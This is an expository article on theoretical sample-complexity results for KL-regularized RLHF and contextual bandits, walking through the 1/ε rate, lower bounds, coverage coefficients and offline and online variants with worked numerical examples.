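# The Zhao–Ye–Gu–Zhang analysis of how many samples KL-regularized RLHF needs

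## What does the paper ask, and what was known before it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Engineers then fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Most also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates, because human judgements cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that stuffs its answers with bold words and emoji.

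Their paper concerns another effect of the penalty, on the number of human judgements that the learner needs. Stating the result takes some vocabulary.

### RLHF as a contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one step per round. A context x arrives from a fixed distribution, and the learner picks an action a and observes a noisy reward for that action only. In RLHF the context is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this a reasonable simplification because each token a model generates only extends the text so far, which lets one treat the finished response as a single action.

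A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy, since it can give different answers to the same prompt.

Feedback comes in two forms. With ratings, a person scores one response, and the score equals the true reward R*(x, a) plus noise. In Nvidia's HelpSteer project, for instance, labellers score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With comparisons, a person sees two responses and picks one. The usual assumption is then the Bradley–Terry model:

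P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = exp(R*(x, a₁)) / [exp(R*(x, a₁)) + exp(R*(x, a₂))]

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. The model cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). It also depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt. This does not matter here, because such a constant does not change which policy is best.

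### The objective with the penalty

The reference policy, π0, is the fixed starting policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty measures distance from it by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL:

KL(π‖π0) = the average of log[π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] over responses drawn from π

The reverse KL divergence between the learned policy π and the reference policy π0 is zero when the two policies agree. If π0 splits its probability evenly between two responses and π always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If π sometimes gives a response that π0 never gives, the divergence is infinite. It is called "reverse" because it averages over responses from π rather than π0.

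The regularized objective is the expected true reward minus the penalty:

Q(π) = E[R*(x, a)] − KL(π‖π0)/η

Here η is the inverse strength of the penalty, so a large η means a weak penalty. (Practitioners usually write β for 1/η.) For any reward function R, the policy that maximizes this kind of objective has a closed form, the Gibbs policy:

π_R(a|x) = π0(a|x)·exp(ηR(x, a)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The Gibbs policy takes the reference policy and tilts it towards high reward. Take one prompt with two responses, true rewards 1 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each half the time. With η = 1 the Gibbs policy gives the better response 73% of the time; with η = 5, more than 99%.

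The suboptimality gap of a learned policy is Q of the best policy minus Q of the learned one. In the example with η = 1, the best policy scores 0.62 and the untrained reference policy scores 0.50, a gap of 0.12. A policy that always gives the better response gets the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, so it scores 0.31 and its gap is also 0.31. In this example, then, maximizing reward alone does worse than not training at all. The sample-size results below all concern this gap rather than the reward alone.

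### Counting samples

Sample complexity is the number of labelled samples that guarantees, with high probability, a gap of at most ε. The paper's main question is how this number grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, a rate of 1/ε means 100 samples and a rate of 1/ε² means 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second. The 1/ε² rate is familiar from statistics, where the error of an average of n noisy measurements falls like 1/√n.

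The learner chooses its reward estimate from a class of candidate reward functions, and the theory assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward function is one of the candidates. If people care about accuracy and every candidate depends only on length, no amount of data will recover the true reward function. The number of samples needed also grows with the logarithm of the class's covering number N, the smallest number of functions such that every candidate is close to one of them on every prompt and response. For a class of 1,000 clearly distinct functions, log N is about 7.

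The other ingredient is coverage, which describes how well data from the reference policy constrain the reward estimate on responses that other policies would give. Zhao and colleagues mainly use a data-coverage coefficient, D². It is the largest possible ratio between two candidate rewards' squared disagreement at a single prompt and response and their average squared disagreement under the reference policy. Suppose there is one prompt with 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and candidate rewards can take any values. Two candidates can then differ on one response and agree on the other 999, so D² is 1,000. If rewards are instead linear in d known features, a well-chosen reference policy reduces D² to the order of d, because each rating also provides information about many other responses.

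Earlier work more often used a cruder coefficient, C, the largest factor by which any policy can give a response more often than the reference policy does. In the example with 1,000 responses, C is also 1,000, but it remains 1,000 no matter how simple the reward functions are.

### The proof that gave 1/ε²

In the older analysis, the learner draws n responses from π0, collects ratings, fits an estimate R̂ of the reward, and outputs π̂, the Gibbs policy of R̂. By regression theory, the mean squared error of R̂, averaged over responses from π0, is of order 1/n. The remaining step is to turn this reward error into a bound on the gap.

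Write π* for the best policy and Q̂ for the regularized objective with R̂ in place of the true reward. Adding and subtracting R̂ gives an exact identity:

Q(π*) − Q(π̂) = E_π*[R* − R̂] + E_π̂[R̂ − R*] + [Q̂(π*) − Q̂(π̂)]

The first two terms are reward errors, averaged over the responses of π* and of π̂. The bracket cannot be positive because π̂ is defined to maximize Q̂, so the proof drops it. The penalty appears explicitly only in that bracket, and the rest of the argument is the same as for an ordinary bandit.

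Next comes coverage. No policy gives any response more than C times as often as π0, so each reward error is at most C times the average absolute error under π0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error. Together:

Q(π*) − Q(π̂) ≤ 2C·√(E_π0[(R̂ − R*)²]) = O(C/√n)

To push this below ε, the learner needs on the order of C²/ε² samples.

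The two-response example shows how loose the final bound is. With η still at 1, suppose the estimated reward is 0.8 instead of 1 for the better response and correct at 0 for the other. The true gap is then about 0.004, while the bound, with C = 2, is 0.57.

Dropping the bracket accounts for little of this. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, had worked out its exact value, −KL(π*‖π̂)/η, which is about −0.004 here. The two reward errors add up to 0.008, so dropping the bracket only doubles the bound. The next step loosens the bound far more, because the proof bounds the two errors separately. They are +0.146 and −0.138, and they nearly cancel because π* and π̂ give the better response at similar rates (73% and 69%). The penalty keeps the two policies this close when their rewards are close, and the older proof doesn't use that either.

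### Earlier theory of RLHF

The first analyses left the KL penalty out of the objective. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards linear in d features. They showed that if the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and always chooses the response with the highest estimate, then on some problems its expected gap in reward from the best policy never falls below 0.1, however much data it has. A pessimistic version, which lowers the estimates for responses poorly covered by the data, achieves a gap of order √(d/n) with n samples under a coverage assumption, so it needs on the order of d/ε² samples to reach a gap of ε.

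Xiong and colleagues then included the penalty in the objective, formulating RLHF as a bandit problem with reverse-KL regularization. Their online algorithm uses a second policy to sample responses whose estimated rewards are uncertain, so it needs no coverage from the starting data. It uses about d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the reward's range.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) also reached 1/ε² in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, in a setting that includes token-by-token generation as well. Their method adds an exploration bonus to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They showed that without this bonus, online DPO can stay at a gap of at least 1/8 for a number of rounds exponential in η, even on a problem with just two responses. This happens because the reference policy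 gives the better response too rarely for the algorithm to learn that it is better.

Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs the reference policy to cover every possible policy. Otherwise, DPO may put probability on a response that the reference policy never gives, which makes the penalty infinite. RLHF with a bounded reward model keeps its divergence from the reference policy below a fixed limit, so the reference policy only needs to cover the policies within that limit. Song and colleagues bound the gap by a coverage coefficient times the square root of the reward error. With a reward error of order 1/n, the sample size is again of order 1/ε².

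So earlier analyses included the penalty in the objective, but it did not improve their rate in ε. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in a follow-up paper, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, that the earlier techniques "simply discard the KL divergence in the target". This is slightly unfair to Xiong and colleagues, whose final bounds keep the negative KL term, although it does not improve their rate.

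### A precedent outside bandits

Two 2023 papers had already shown theoretical benefits of KL regularization, so the 2024 paper's description of its authors as "the first to theoretically demonstrate the power of KL-regularization" is too broad. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues obtained a rate of η/ε for Markov decision processes, where each action also affects the situation the learner faces next. They noted the improvement over 1/ε², the best possible rate for the same task without regularization. Their regularizer was entropy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. A sequel, *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, extended the η/ε rate to KL penalties for problems with finitely many states and for linear problems, and presented its results as evidence that KL regularization benefits RLHF.

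Researchers in the field knew of the precedent. In May 2024 Xie and colleagues remarked that tighter bounds "in the vein of" Tiapkin's work should be possible when the penalty is strong. The 2025 follow-up calls that work a "notable exception". *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026), which has two of the same authors, credits Tiapkin and colleagues with first demonstrating the fast rate.

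Tiapkin and colleagues studied a different setting, pure exploration, where the learner is judged only on its final policy. Their fast algorithm estimates how actions lead from one state to the next. In the bandit model of RLHF, the learner must instead estimate the reward, which may belong to a very general class of functions and may be observable only through comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also make a narrower claim, to have proved the first 1/ε bound for contextual bandits with a KL penalty, and this claim is more consistent with earlier work.

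Zhao and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in November 2024 and revised it in February 2025. They presented it at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop with an abstract that does not mention lower bounds. Their abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 main conference adds matching lower bounds and keeps the broad claim to be first.

Zhao and colleagues ask whether the KL penalty changes how many samples are needed, or whether learning from noisy judgements takes on the order of 1/ε² samples with or without it. They also ask about online data, meaning judgements of the partly trained policy's own responses. Xie and colleagues had shown that a learner with a poor reference policy must explore deliberately. The second question is whether collecting online data still saves samples, compared with learning from a fixed dataset, when the reference policy already covers the responses well.

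## How does the KL penalty turn 1/ε² into 1/ε?

The older proof gives a looser bound because it bounds the two reward errors separately, even though they nearly cancel. Zhao and colleagues analyze the reward and the KL penalty together throughout. Their argument is easiest to follow using a formula that rewrites the suboptimality gap as a KL divergence.

### The gap as a distance from the best policy

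The best policy π* is the Gibbs policy of the true reward. Taking logarithms of the Gibbs formula and solving for the reward gives

R*(x, a) = (1/η)·log[π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)] + (1/η)·log Z*(x)

where Z*(x) is the normalizing constant. Now substitute this for the reward in Q(π). The reward part contains log(π*/π0), the penalty contains log(π/π0), and the reference policy cancels:

Q(π) = E[log Z*(x)]/η − KL(π‖π*)/η

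The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π = π*. So for any policy at all,

Q(π*) − Q(π) = KL(π‖π*)/η

The gap measures a policy's divergence from the best policy, π*, whereas the penalty in the objective uses divergence from the reference policy. In the earlier example with η = 1, the policy that always gives the better response has a divergence of −log 0.73 = 0.31 from π*, which matches the gap computed there directly.

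The identity is older than the 2024 paper and has uses other than counting samples. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used it to argue that RLHF amounts to updating a prior, the reference policy, on evidence from the reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes the divergence from π* as a single score for comparing training methods, since it combines reward and penalty.

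### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Suppose the learner's estimate R̂ has error Δ = R̂ − R*, and the learner outputs π̂, the Gibbs policy of R̂. To see how much this error worsens the policy, we add it gradually by letting π_t be the Gibbs policy of R* + tΔ. As t goes from 0 to 1, π_t moves from π* to π̂.

At t = 0 the gap is zero. Since no policy has a negative gap, this is a minimum, and the slope of the gap there is zero too. That removes the first-order term. Differentiating the identity gives the slope everywhere else, which is ηt times the variance of Δ over responses drawn from π_t. Integrating from 0 to 1 yields

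Q(π*) − Q(π̂) = (η/2)·Var_{π_s}(Δ)

for some s between 0 and 1. The variance is taken over the responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. It is a variance rather than a mean square because adding the same amount to every response's reward leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged.

With two responses whose true rewards are 0.5 and 0, a uniform reference policy and η = 2, the best policy gives the first response 73.1% of the time. If the learner overestimates that response's reward by 0.1, this rises to 76.9%. The learned policy then gets 0.0187 more reward than the best one but 0.0206 more penalty, for a net loss of about 0.0018. Halving the overestimate to 0.05 reduces the loss to about 0.0005, roughly a quarter as much. Near the best policy, a small shift in probability changes the reward and the penalty by almost the same amount, so the loss is only a second-order difference between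 them.

A learner that simply picks the response with the highest estimated reward lacks this protection, so its worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to its estimation error. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.41, and the learner overestimates the second by 0.1. It then always picks the second and loses 0.09. With half the error, it could still pick the wrong response from a pair half as far apart, losing 0.045. With η = 2 and a uniform reference policy, the original error of 0.1 shifts about five percentage points of the Gibbs policy's probability to the second response, and the policy's gap is about 0.0025.

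The rate is faster because, with the KL penalty, the loss scales with the squared reward error instead of the error itself. Reward errors typically shrink like 1/√n with n samples, so reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/ε² samples if the loss is proportional to the error, but about η/ε if it is proportional to η times the squared error.

Squaring the error helps only when the error is small compared with 1/η. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a learner that cannot distinguish two reward functions that differ by Δ. Ignoring the number of actions, they find a loss of order ηΔ² when ηΔ is small and of order Δ when it is large. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same change in problems with many steps. With a weak penalty (large η), the learner must therefore know the reward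 quite accurately before the fast rate begins.

Zhao and colleagues use a looser version of the variance formula, their Lemma 3.9:

Q(π*) − Q(π̂) ≤ η·E_{π_s}[Δ²]

Zhao et al. first state an equality with η times the variance, then bound the variance by the mean square. The equality isn't quite right as stated, because the lemma omits a factor between 0 and 1 that appears in their proof. The inequality still holds, and the theorem needs only the inequality.

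In the two-response example with an error of 0.1, the lemma gives a bound of about 0.015, which is eight times the true gap, while the older argument gives 0.28. More importantly, halving the error divides the lemma's bound by about four and the older bound by two.

### What D² measures

Lemma 3.9 requires the reward error to be small on average over responses from π_s, but least squares makes it small on average over responses from whichever policy produced the data. The learner cannot sample from π_s because π_s depends on the unknown true reward.

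The data-coverage coefficient D² provides a first link between the two. By its definition, for any two candidate rewards R and R′ and any response that the reference policy can give,

[R(x, a) − R′(x, a)]² ≤ D²·E_π0[(R − R′)²]

A small average error under the reference policy therefore guarantees a small error on every single response.

For rewards linear in d features, write φ(x, a) for the feature vector and Σ for the average of φφᵀ under the reference policy. Then D² is at most the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. This bound is large when some response has features that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a response is in prose or verse, and the reference policy writes verse 1% of the time. A mistake about verse adds a hundredth of its square to the average squared error, so D² is 100. If the reference policy wrote prose and verse equally often, D²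 would be 2, the number of features.

The reference policy that brings D² down to the order of d comes from a standard result on the design of experiments (G-optimal design). Engineers don't choose a fine-tuned language model to make D² small, so order d is a favourable case that we shouldn't expect in practice.

### Two-stage sampling

Using D² alone, the learner could rate only the reference policy's responses. The gap would then be at most ηD² times the mean squared error, and the learner would need on the order of ηD²/ε ratings. Zhao and colleagues avoid multiplying D² by 1/ε with an algorithm they call two-stage mixed-policy sampling:

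1. Draw m prompts, sample one response to each from the reference policy, and collect ratings.
2. Fit a first reward estimate R̂₀ by least squares, and compute its Gibbs policy, the intermediate policy.
3. Draw n new prompts, sample one response to each from the intermediate policy, and collect ratings.
4. Refit the reward on all m + n ratings to get R̂, and output its Gibbs policy.

The first stage only needs to produce a rough estimate of the reward for every response. Ignoring log N and the scale of the rewards, the mean squared error under the reference policy after m ratings is of order 1/m, so the squared error on any one response is at most of order D²/m. Choosing m of order η²D² therefore keeps every error below 1/η. The same bound holds for the final estimate R̂, because the refit includes the first-stage ratings.

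Errors this small keep the policies close to each other. A Gibbs policy weights each response by the exponential of η times its reward. The reward that defines π_s lies between R* and R̂, so it is within 1/η of R* and within 2/η of R̂₀. The exponentials then differ by a factor of at most e², and the normalizing constants by at most another e². So π_s gives any response at most e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the intermediate policy does.

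The second stage collects n ratings of responses sampled from the intermediate policy. That policy stays fixed during the stage, so ordinary regression theory bounds the mean squared error under it by a term of order 1/n. Under π_s, the error is larger by at most a factor of e⁴, whatever the value of D². By Lemma 3.9, the gap is then at most of order η/n, so n of order η/ε suffices.

In this analysis, online data still help when the reference policy covers the responses well, which answers the paper's second question. They help because D² is added to the 1/ε term in the sample size instead of multiplying it. The learner also needs no bonus for uncertain responses and updates the sampling policy only once. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single update suits practice, where collecting human judgements while the model keeps changing is expensive.

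### The theorem in numbers

Theorem 3.8 adds the factors left out so far. Let the rewards lie between 0 and B, and let δ be a small allowed probability of failure. Up to constants, the sample sizes are

m = η²D²·B²·log(N/δ)

n = (η/ε)·B²·log(N/δ)

With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the final policy's gap is then at most a constant times ε. The covering number N also depends on how finely one distinguishes the candidate rewards. The theorem requires finer distinctions as ε shrinks, so log N can grow slowly too.

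With η = 10, D² = 20 and B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first stage needs about 2,000 ratings regardless of the target ε. At ε = 0.001, the second stage needs about 10,000, for a total of 12,000, while the argument that uses only the reference policy's responses requires about 200,000. The 1/ε term dominates only when ε is below 1/(ηD²), which is 0.005 here. At ε = 0.05, the second stage needs only 200 ratings, so halving ε raises the total from 2,200 to just 2,400.

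The theorem is better evidence of how the sample size grows than of the actual labelling budget, because the constants in its proof are large. The proof requires m to be at least 128 times the expression above. In the second stage, a regression constant of 43 multiplied by e⁴ gives more than 2,000. With D² = 20, e⁴ is larger than the D² it replaces, so the proof as written would not show that two stages beat one in this example. A larger first stage would reduce the e⁴ factor, since smaller errors keep the policies closer together.

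The regression step also depends on realizability. If every candidate reward is wrong by some minimum amount, Δ and the bound on the gap stop shrinking. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to this case with a related quadratic bound, and its guarantee includes an explicit term for the mismatch.

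### Learning from comparisons

Most RLHF data are comparisons rather than ratings. To handle comparisons, Zhao and colleagues keep the two stages but sample two responses to each prompt, both from the same policy. The learner then uses maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model instead of least squares, picking the candidate reward that makes the observed choices most probable.

Comparisons don't determine the shift b(x) in each prompt's rewards, so the proof subtracts it before applying the quadratic bound. The numerator of D² likewise now allows a shift for each prompt, and the denominator becomes the variance of the disagreement over the reference policy's responses.

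Theorem 4.7 then gives the same sample sizes with e^B in place of B²:

m = η²D²·e^B·log(N/δ)

n = (η/ε)·e^B·log(N/δ)

The exponential comes from the flat ends of the Bradley–Terry curve. When two responses have equal rewards, raising one reward by 0.1 raises that response's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. When one response is ahead by 5, the same increase adds about 0.06 percentage points, because that response already wins more than 99% of the time. The slope at a reward difference of B is of order e^(−B), so comparisons between very unequal responses give little information about the size of the difference.

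For B = 5, e^B is about 148, and for B = 10 it is about 22,000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this factor can be exponentially large and note that it is common in RLHF theory. The factor doesn't change the rate in ε, but when rewards span a wide range, it could easily outweigh the reduction in samples from the faster rate.

The theorem covers methods that fit a separate reward model, whose outputs engineers can clip to a fixed range. Zhao and colleagues say the boundedness assumption does not carry over to direct methods such as DPO.

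### The planning oracle

Both versions of the algorithm assume a planning oracle, a procedure that takes a reward function and returns its Gibbs policy exactly. The algorithm calls the oracle once after each fit. Computing the policy is simple arithmetic when there are five possible responses, but for a language model the normalizing constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible text.

Zhao and colleagues note that existing methods, such as rejection sampling, approximate the oracle. Rejection sampling draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each with a probability that rises with its reward. Exact rejection sampling can be slow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, η = 10, and nearly all of a prompt's responses have rewards close to 0, it could take up to about 22,000 draws to keep one response. These draws need no human ratings, so they don't count toward the sample complexity, but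 they do take computation.

The usual alternative is to train the model's weights towards the Gibbs policy, but training may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of approximating it, and observe that a given model may be unable to represent the target. The identity at the start of this section holds for any policy, so the gap of a trained policy π is KL(π‖π*)/η even if π misses the target. More ratings move the target closer to π*, but they don't correct the training's failure to reach it.

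### The synthetic experiment

The paper's only experiment uses simulated data. Each context is a random point on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, and there are five actions. An action's reward is the inner product of the context with a hidden ten-dimensional vector specific to that action. The reference policy picks actions uniformly at random. Zhao and colleagues repeat each trial ten times, for both ratings and comparisons.

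When the two stages use equal numbers of samples, mixed sampling reaches a much smaller gap than drawing the same total number from the reference policy alone. The strength of the penalty also strongly affects how many samples the learner needs. Both results are consistent with the theory, and the first suggests that the proof's constants are larger than necessary.

However, the setting satisfies nearly every assumption by construction. The true reward is exactly linear, and the learner can compute the Gibbs policy exactly. With contexts spread evenly over the sphere, D² is 50, the smallest possible value for a linear problem with 50 unknown parameters. The experiment involves no text or human judgements, so it provides very little evidence about language models, where coverage and optimization are the hard parts.

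Liu's simulations test the rate more directly, although also on small artificial problems. In a two-action decision problem, the worst-case gap first falls like 1/√N in the number of samples N and then like 1/N. For each of the four penalty strengths tested, the change comes at about the sample size the theory predicts.

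## Is the rate the best possible, and how much coverage does it need?

The two-stage theorem shows that on the order of η/ε ratings are enough when ε is small, but a better algorithm might manage with fewer. Zhao and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound that holds for every algorithm, including those that choose which response people rate next. In Theorem 3.6 for ratings and Theorem 4.6 for comparisons, they prove that on some problems any algorithm needs at least on the order of

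min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·log N

labelled samples.

### The hard case

The proof uses M equally likely prompts with two responses each, and a reference policy that gives each response half the time. One response has a reward of 1/2 + c and the other 1/2, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Each rating is either 1 or 0, and the reward is the probability of a 1.

Finding the better response to a prompt is like telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one, which takes on the order of 1/c² flips. Prompts arrive at random, and ratings for one prompt give no information about another, so the learner needs on the order of M/c² ratings in total. With far fewer ratings, it does little better than guessing on every prompt.

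How much a guess costs depends on c. Because the gap equals KL(π‖π*)/η, a policy that gives the better response at most half the time has a gap on that prompt of at least

log cosh(ηc/2)/η

where cosh z is the average of e^z and e^(−z). This is about ηc²/8 when ηc is small and about c/2 when ηc is large. Zhao and colleagues choose c just large enough that guessing costs more than ε. With a strong penalty, c is of order √(ε/η), and M/c² becomes ηM/ε. With a weak penalty, c is of order ε, and M/c² becomes M/ε². The two cases meet where ηc is about 1, which happens when η is about 1/ε.

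Ignoring constants, if η is 10 and ε is 0.001, then c is 0.01 and each prompt needs 10,000 ratings. Halving ε divides c by √2, which doubles the number of ratings. If η is 10,000 and ε is still 0.001, then c is 0.001 and each prompt needs a million ratings. Halving ε now halves c, which quadruples the number of ratings.

Each prompt has two possible answers, so there are N = 2^M candidate reward functions and log N is about 0.69M. This is why the theorem has log N where the argument has M. The proof's last line mistakenly sets N equal to M, but the theorem holds with the correct count.

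For comparisons, the rewards are c and 0. The better response wins with probability about 1/2 + c/4, so the learner again needs on the order of 1/c² comparisons per prompt. These rewards differ by less than 1/4, so the example cannot show whether the factor e^B in the upper bound for comparisons is necessary.

### What "matching" covers

The lower bounds match the second-stage term, (η/ε)·log N, when ε is small. They do not match the first-stage term, η²D²·log N, although Zhao and colleagues describe the bounds as matching.

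The difference between the upper and lower bounds can be large even in the hard case, where D² equals M because two candidate rewards may disagree about a single prompt. With η = 10 and M = 1,000, the first stage needs about 100,000·log N ratings whatever the target ε. At ε = 0.01, the lower bound is only 1,000·log N. The bounds agree only once ε falls to about 0.0001.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

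Two-stage sampling collects new ratings partway through. Coverage matters more when the learner has only a fixed set of responses from the reference policy, which is often the case.

The 2024 paper's result for this case assumes coverage of every policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2ηB, a condition Song and colleagues introduced. Let C_ρ be the largest factor by which any policy in this KL ball can give a response more often than the reference policy does. The policy π_s in Lemma 3.9 lies in the ball, so the squared reward error under π_s is at most C_ρ times the error under the reference policy. The learner therefore needs on the order of C_ρ·η/ε samples, compared with C_ρ²/ε² in Song and colleagues' analysis.

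The coefficient now multiplies η/ε, and it can be very large. With η = 10 and B = 1, the ball has radius 20. If the reference policy gives some response one time in a million, a policy that always gives that response has a divergence of only 13.8, so it lies inside the ball and C_ρ is at least a million. But a Gibbs policy for rewards between 0 and 1 can make a response at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as frequent as it is under the reference policy. The condition therefore requires coverage of policies that the learner would never output.

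*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduces the requirement to single-policy coverage, which means the data only has to cover the responses of the best policy, π*. The method is pessimistic in that it subtracts an uncertainty term from each estimated reward, then outputs the Gibbs policy for the adjusted rewards.

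Pessimism helps when the data contain no ratings for a rare response. In one example, a prompt has two responses and η = 20. The reference policy gives the first response 99.99% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 0. A dataset of 1,000 ratings probably contains none for the rare response, so the data don't constrain its estimated reward. If the estimate happens to be 1, the Gibbs policy gives the rare response 69% of the time and has a gap of about 0.63. A pessimistic learner assigns the unrated response a low estimated reward and avoids it. D² is 10,000 here, but the single-policy coefficient, the largest value of π*(a|x)/π0(a|x), is about 1 because π* almost never gives the rare response.

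This works in general because, by Lemma 3.9, the gap is at most η times the average squared reward error under π_s, a policy somewhere on the path from π* to the learned policy. With high probability, a pessimistic learner never overestimates a reward. Moving along the path therefore lowers the reward most for the responses with the largest error, and the Gibbs policy shifts away from them. The average squared error is greatest at the start of the path, under π*, so only the responses of π* need coverage.

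The resulting sample size is of order η·D²_π*·log N/ε, where D²_π* is a version of D² for the best policy's responses. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order η·C^π*·log N/ε, where C^π* is the single-policy coefficient, so the sample size must scale with coverage when the dataset is fixed. They acknowledge that D²_π* and C^π* do not fully match.

Now suppose the rare response in the example is the good one, with a true reward of 1. The best policy gives it 69% of the time, so C^π* is about 6,900. With offline sampling, only one rating in 10,000 concerns this response, however many ratings the learner already has. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the offline rate is about 140 million ratings. Two-stage sampling needs about 4 million in its first stage and 20,000 in its second. Once the first stage has shown that the rare response is good, the intermediate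 policy gives it often and most of the new ratings concern it, so coverage affects only the number of ratings needed in the first stage.

### Changing the penalty

The revised version of the offline paper also covers other penalties, of the form E_π0[f(π/π0)]/η. Reverse KL is the case f(w) = w·log w, where w is the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π0. The second derivative of this f is 1/w, so its curvature shrinks toward zero as w grows. If f is strongly convex, meaning its second derivative stays above some positive constant, Zhao and colleagues obtain the 1/ε rate with no coverage condition.

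A strongly convex penalty bounds the loss by the squared reward error under the reference policy, which is the policy the data come from. Reverse KL has weaker curvature, which multiplies each response's squared error by w and makes the bound depend on coverage.

However, this loss is measured against a different target. One strongly convex choice is f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, which gives a chi-squared penalty. In the example with the good rare response, the KL penalty for giving it 69% of the time is about 0.29, compared with a maximum reward of 1. The chi-squared penalty with the same η is about 118. The best policy under chi-squared therefore hardly uses the rare response, even though it is good, so the learner needs no coverage of such responses.

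### The multi-armed case

In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji and colleagues close the remaining gap for problems where each prompt and response has its own unknown reward. With S prompts and A responses, they show that pessimism needs, up to logarithms,

ηSAC^π*/ε samples under a strong penalty (η below about 1/ε)

SAC^π*/ε² samples under a weak one

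and that no algorithm does better in either regime. The earlier offline analysis gives a bound larger by a factor of SA here, because its uncertainty term has to cover a whole class of functions at once.

Their lower bound for weak penalties uses problems with several equally good responses. An ordinary bandit learner can pick any one of them, but even a very weak KL penalty makes the best policy spread its probability over all of them, which keeps C^π* small. In the hardest version, two-thirds of the responses are worse than the rest and C^π* is only 3, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to A.

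The result also shows that the first-stage term in the 2024 theorem, η²D², is unnecessary in the M-prompt hard case used to prove the lower bound. In that case, S is M, A is 2 and C^π* is at most 2, so pessimism with a fixed dataset needs on the order of ηM/ε ratings, up to logarithms. The result does not settle whether the term is necessary for general reward classes. This matters for language models, where treating every possible text as a separate action would make A extremely large.

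### Online learning with a bonus

An online learner can seek out responses missing from its data. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and colleagues, who include all four of the 2024 paper's authors, remove that paper's coverage assumption, which they call "not compatible with the practical applications of RLHF."

They measure performance by regret, the sum of the suboptimality gaps over all T rounds. In each round, their algorithm fits the reward to all the ratings so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and samples a response from the Gibbs policy of the result. The bonus makes the learner optimistic instead of pessimistic, so with high probability it never underestimates a reward. Along the path from π* to the learned policy, the average squared error is now greatest under the learned policy itself. The next response to be rated also comes from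 that policy, so wherever the error is large, the learner soon collects data to reduce it.

To bound the total error, Zhao and colleagues use the eluder dimension, which measures how often new responses can surprise a learner given what it has already seen. The uncertainty about the response in round t is

U_t² = max over R, R′ of [R(x_t, a_t) − R′(x_t, a_t)]² / (λ + Σ_{i<t} [R(x_i, a_i) − R′(x_i, a_i)]²)

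where R and R′ are candidate rewards and λ is a small positive constant. The ratio resembles D², with the learner's own past data in place of the reference policy's average. The eluder dimension d is the largest possible sum of min(1, U_t²) over T rounds, for any sequence of prompts and responses. If K responses have separate unknown rewards, a response that already has k ratings adds at most 1/k, so d is of order K·log T. For rewards linear in a set of features, it is of the order of the number of features, up to a logarithm.

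The regret is then of order η·d·log N·log T. (The theorem's bound is η·d·log(NT/δ), and d can also grow with log T.) Earlier bounds grew like √T. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The number of samples needed again grows like 1/ε, with d in place of a coverage coefficient.

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to Markov decision processes with H steps. Their proof replaces the best policy with the learned policy one step at a time, so each replacement looks like a bandit problem. Errors from later steps accumulate and multiply the regret by H². The paper leaves open whether this factor can be smaller. The extension also requires a richer class of candidate functions, one that contains the result of looking one step ahead from any of its members.

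### Learning without a bonus

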